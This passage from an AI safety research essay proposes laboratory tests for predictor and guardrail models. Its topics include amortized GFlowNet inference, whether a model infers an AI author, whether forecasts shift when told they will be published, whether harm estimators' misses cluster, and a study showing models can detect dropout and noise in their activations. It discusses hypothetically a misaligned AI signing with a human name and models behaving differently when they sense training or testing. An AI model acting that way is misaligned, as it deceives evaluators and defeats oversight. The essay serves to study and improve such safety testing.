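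p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum covers every possible middle Z′. A language model can easily compute the top line for any one middle, but nobody can add up the bottom line over all of them.

Hu and colleagues avoided the sum by fine-tuning the model with a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) objective, which trains it to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward was the pretrained model's probability for the complete text. This is called amortized inference because most of the computation for the search happens during training instead of for each new question.

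Mode collapse, which is common in ordinary reinforcement learning, can badly distort an average. Suppose three explanations have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a claim has a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of being true under them, respectively. The correct average is 61%, but a system that always picked the most likely explanation would return 90%.

In a simple demonstration, a 6-billion-parameter model was prompted for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The KL divergence between its outputs and a uniform distribution was 3.37 before GFlowNet training and about 0.0001 afterwards. Reward-maximizing training taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their distribution highly skewed. On harder tasks, the GFlowNet method beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with only ten labelled examples. It also beat supervised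 fine-tuning and reward maximization by 63% on integer arithmetic.

*Proof Flow* (2024) then applied the method to formal proofs in a preliminary study. Bengio and colleagues now describe the Explainer as a learned proposal model of this kind. The method appears compatible with consequence invariance, because the reward depends on a text's probability and not on its effects on the world.

The target in these experiments was the language model's posterior, which can be wrong. If the model treats copied pages as independent sources, a perfect sampler will reproduce the mistake. Researchers could test the sampling separately in small artificial worlds with ten unknown true-or-false facts, where a program can calculate the exact probability of each of the 1,024 combinations. If the Explainer's samples drifted further from the exact probabilities as the number of unknown facts grew, that would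 count against it.

### Which author and date does the model infer?

The conditioning route needs requests for work that is ambitious enough to be useful but still likely to have come from humans. To look for them, the laboratory would write a series of prompts on one subject, from an ordinary paper to a historic breakthrough. After each prompt, and again after a page of the model's continuation, it would add the start of an author or date field and read the probabilities the model assigns to different names and years. Experts would also score the quality of the work.

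The laboratory would mainly measure how the probability of an AI author changes as quality rises. If that probability stayed below 0.1% until quality stopped improving, the route could work. If it passed 5% while quality was still rising, users would have to give up some of the model's ability or accept a serious risk. The measured probability is a lower limit, because the author field reveals only AIs that would admit to being AIs, and a misaligned AI would probably sign with a human name. The laboratory could also check whether more ambitious prompts activate the internal features that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

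The model trained on text from before 1931 would be a useful control, because it should assign almost no probability to an AI author. If that probability also rose with ambition, the wording of the field would probably be responsible.

The laboratory should measure both the year the model gives as the current date and the year its grammar implies, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that a prompt can change the stated year without changing the implied one.

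In Scientist AI, the Predictor can assign a high probability to "an AI wrote this document" without harm. It would be a failure if changing the author of an unrelated document changed the Predictor's answer about the melting point of iron.

### Does publication change the forecast?

To find out whether a model adjusts its forecasts for their effects, the laboratory would ask each question under several conditions. It would tell the model in one condition that nobody will read the forecast, and in another that a newspaper will publish it. In a third, it would tell the model that the newspaper will publish someone else's forecast on an unrelated subject. This controls for the possibility that any mention of a newspaper leads a language model to write in a more journalistic style.

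The test measures the change in log-odds between conditions. Publishing a prediction cannot affect tomorrow's rainfall or last year's election, so a consistently larger change on those questions than in the third condition would count against either route. A change may be correct for a bank run, because a published prediction can influence whether one happens.

To help tell a correct change from a dangerous one, the laboratory could compare the model's answers to two questions. The prompt would include the rules of the earlier bank example, under which both 20% and 98% are accurate forecasts of failure. The laboratory would ask first for the chance of failure and then for the chance of survival, for which the accurate answers are 80% and 2%.

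| Pattern | Chance of failure | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the more predictable outcome | 98% | 2% |
| Favours higher numbers | 98% | 80% |
| Favours the bank's survival | 20% | 80% |

The first pattern would be the most worrying if it persisted across many invented examples with different kinds of outcome. The last pattern would also count against the Scientist AI Predictor, even though saving banks is harmless, because the Predictor is supposed to have no preference between outcomes. A language model that showed the last pattern might only be predicting what a responsible author would write.

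The laboratory can test the Scientist AI stand-in more precisely by asking how likely the bank would be to fail after each possible figure was published. The rules fix the right answers, so the stand-in should give a 20% chance of failure if 10% is published and a 98% chance if 60% is published. None of these questions should change the probability it gives that the bank made bad loans last year. *Joint Scoring Rules* showed in toy experiments that training can teach a model to influence outcomes, but a laboratory still has to check whether a model does this without such training.

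### Do missed harms come in clusters?

The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare assumes that an estimator will seldom miss many related harms at once. To test this, the laboratory would need hundreds of families of related questions, and would record every question that the estimator wrongly marks as safe. One family might be 20 questions about successive messages that slowly isolate a vulnerable person, where reviewers agree that each message is harmful. An average error rate would not show whether the misses fall in the same families.

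Suppose two estimators each miss 1% of the harms. If the first one's misses are independent, its chance of missing all 20 questions in a family is 10⁻⁴⁰. The second misses every question in one family out of 200, and its other misses are scattered. The laboratory can detect the difference by looking at pairs of questions from the same family. After a miss on one question, the chance of a miss on the other is 1% for the first estimator and about 50% for the second.

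Strong clustering would undermine the claim that coordinated errors are rare. The laboratory should then train many estimators from different random starting points and compare those with similar losses to investigate the cause. If they all missed the same families, the data or the training method would be the likely cause, but chance would be a better explanation if each missed different ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to training steps, might help sample such networks.

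Missing data can also make an honest estimator wrong about a whole family. The laboratory should therefore include artificial worlds with a known posterior, so that researchers can distinguish the estimator's errors from gaps in the evidence.

On the conditioning route, the estimator is a simulated safety reviewer, so the laboratory would run each family with several prompts, each giving the reviewer a different name and background. If one careless reviewer missed whole families that another caught, the choice of prompt would itself be a safety risk.

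The laboratory should also test outputs that another program has chosen because the estimator rates them as safe. An estimator that misses 1% of harmful outputs picked at random might miss 30% of the harmful outputs chosen this way, and a guardrail on a capable agent will receive similar outputs.

### Can a model tell training from use?

Any of these tests could mislead if the model behaved differently when it could tell it was being trained or tested. Only one of the three works so far on LawZero's *Research* page is an experiment, and it concerns one way this might happen. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

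The experiments used two kinds of disturbance. *Dropout* sets a random share of the model's internal numbers to zero and scales up the rest. Some developers use it in training and switch it off afterwards. *Gaussian noise* adds a small random amount to each number, and people sometimes use it when running a finished model. Recognizing dropout could therefore give a model evidence that it was in training, whatever the prompt contained.

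| Question put to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two sentences has the disturbance? | Every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100% |
| Does this sentence have a disturbance? | With none, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At full strength, most did so at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise |
| Is it dropout or noise? | Most models were above chance on average, but only two Qwen models improved steadily as both disturbances grew |
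| Is it dropout or noise, after labelled examples? | Most models improved, and three passed 75% |

The researchers checked that the disturbances did not simply push models towards one answer. At the strengths they used, models still correctly answered at least 95% of easy questions about the sentences. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", did not reproduce the two Qwen models' pattern. But the wording of the labels mattered a great deal. Qwen3-32B correctly chose "noise" in only 14.5% of the strongest noise trials, but with the labels "masking" and "jitter" it identified noise in 86.7%.

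The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B could already locate a disturbance better than chance, although it could not tell whether a single sentence had one. Researchers taking the conditioning route therefore cannot assume that a purely pretrained model is free of the problem.

These results do not show that the models recognized real training or changed their behaviour because of it. According to the models' technical reports, developers had not used either disturbance in training, and many recent models omit dropout entirely. Fornasiere and colleagues next want to find out whether models trained with dropout recognize it more easily. They also cite an Anthropic report that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions", so models may have other ways to tell them apart.

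The laboratory can allow for this by running each test with and without weak dropout and comparing the answers. If an estimator caught 90% of harms with dropout but only 60% without it, while its answers to easy questions stayed the same, the test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The finding also complicates a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that controlled noise might make training less likely to concentrate on dangerous Predictors, because a Predictor that could detect the noise might treat it as a sign of training.

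### What small tests cannot show

A good result on today's models might not hold for stronger ones. GPT-4 could not clearly beat a constant 50% forecast in 2023, and less than three years later the best systems were within three points of superforecasters on ForecastBench. In Krestnikov's experiment, the preference for correct solutions over random errors appeared only in the 86-million-parameter model. Dangerous abilities could appear just as unevenly. A model too weak to plan inside its network will pass any test for harmful planning, and one too weak to imitate a clever misaligned AI will produce harmless imitations. The laboratory should repeat each test on models of several sizes and look for trends, though these might not hold for models larger than those it tests.

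Even a large test can't rule out rare failures. If an estimator misses none of 10,000 independent families of harms, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its rate of missing whole families is below about 0.03%. At that rate, there could still be about 3,000 such failures in ten million similar situations. The test also covers only the kinds of harm that its designers thought of.

Another difficulty is that many open models were trained on a lot of AI-written text. The probability they assign to an AI author partly reflects how often such text appeared in training, so it may not predict what a model trained on a cleaner corpus would infer. Models trained only on old text avoid this problem but are too weak to produce the ambitious work that the author test is about. In the alignment pretraining experiments, adding artificial documents about AI equal to about 1% of the training data could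 greatly change a model's choices, so two corpora that look similar might give different results.

AI writing also makes the page-count test harder to apply to the real web. A thousand people might publish a claim under their own names after asking the same assistant about it. Contextualized records would list a thousand authors and dates, and a Predictor that treated the articles as independent could become almost certain of a claim the assistant got wrong. The laboratory could add this case to its artificial corpora, where it controls who copied whom, but it would often have no record of which authors on the web had used the assistant.
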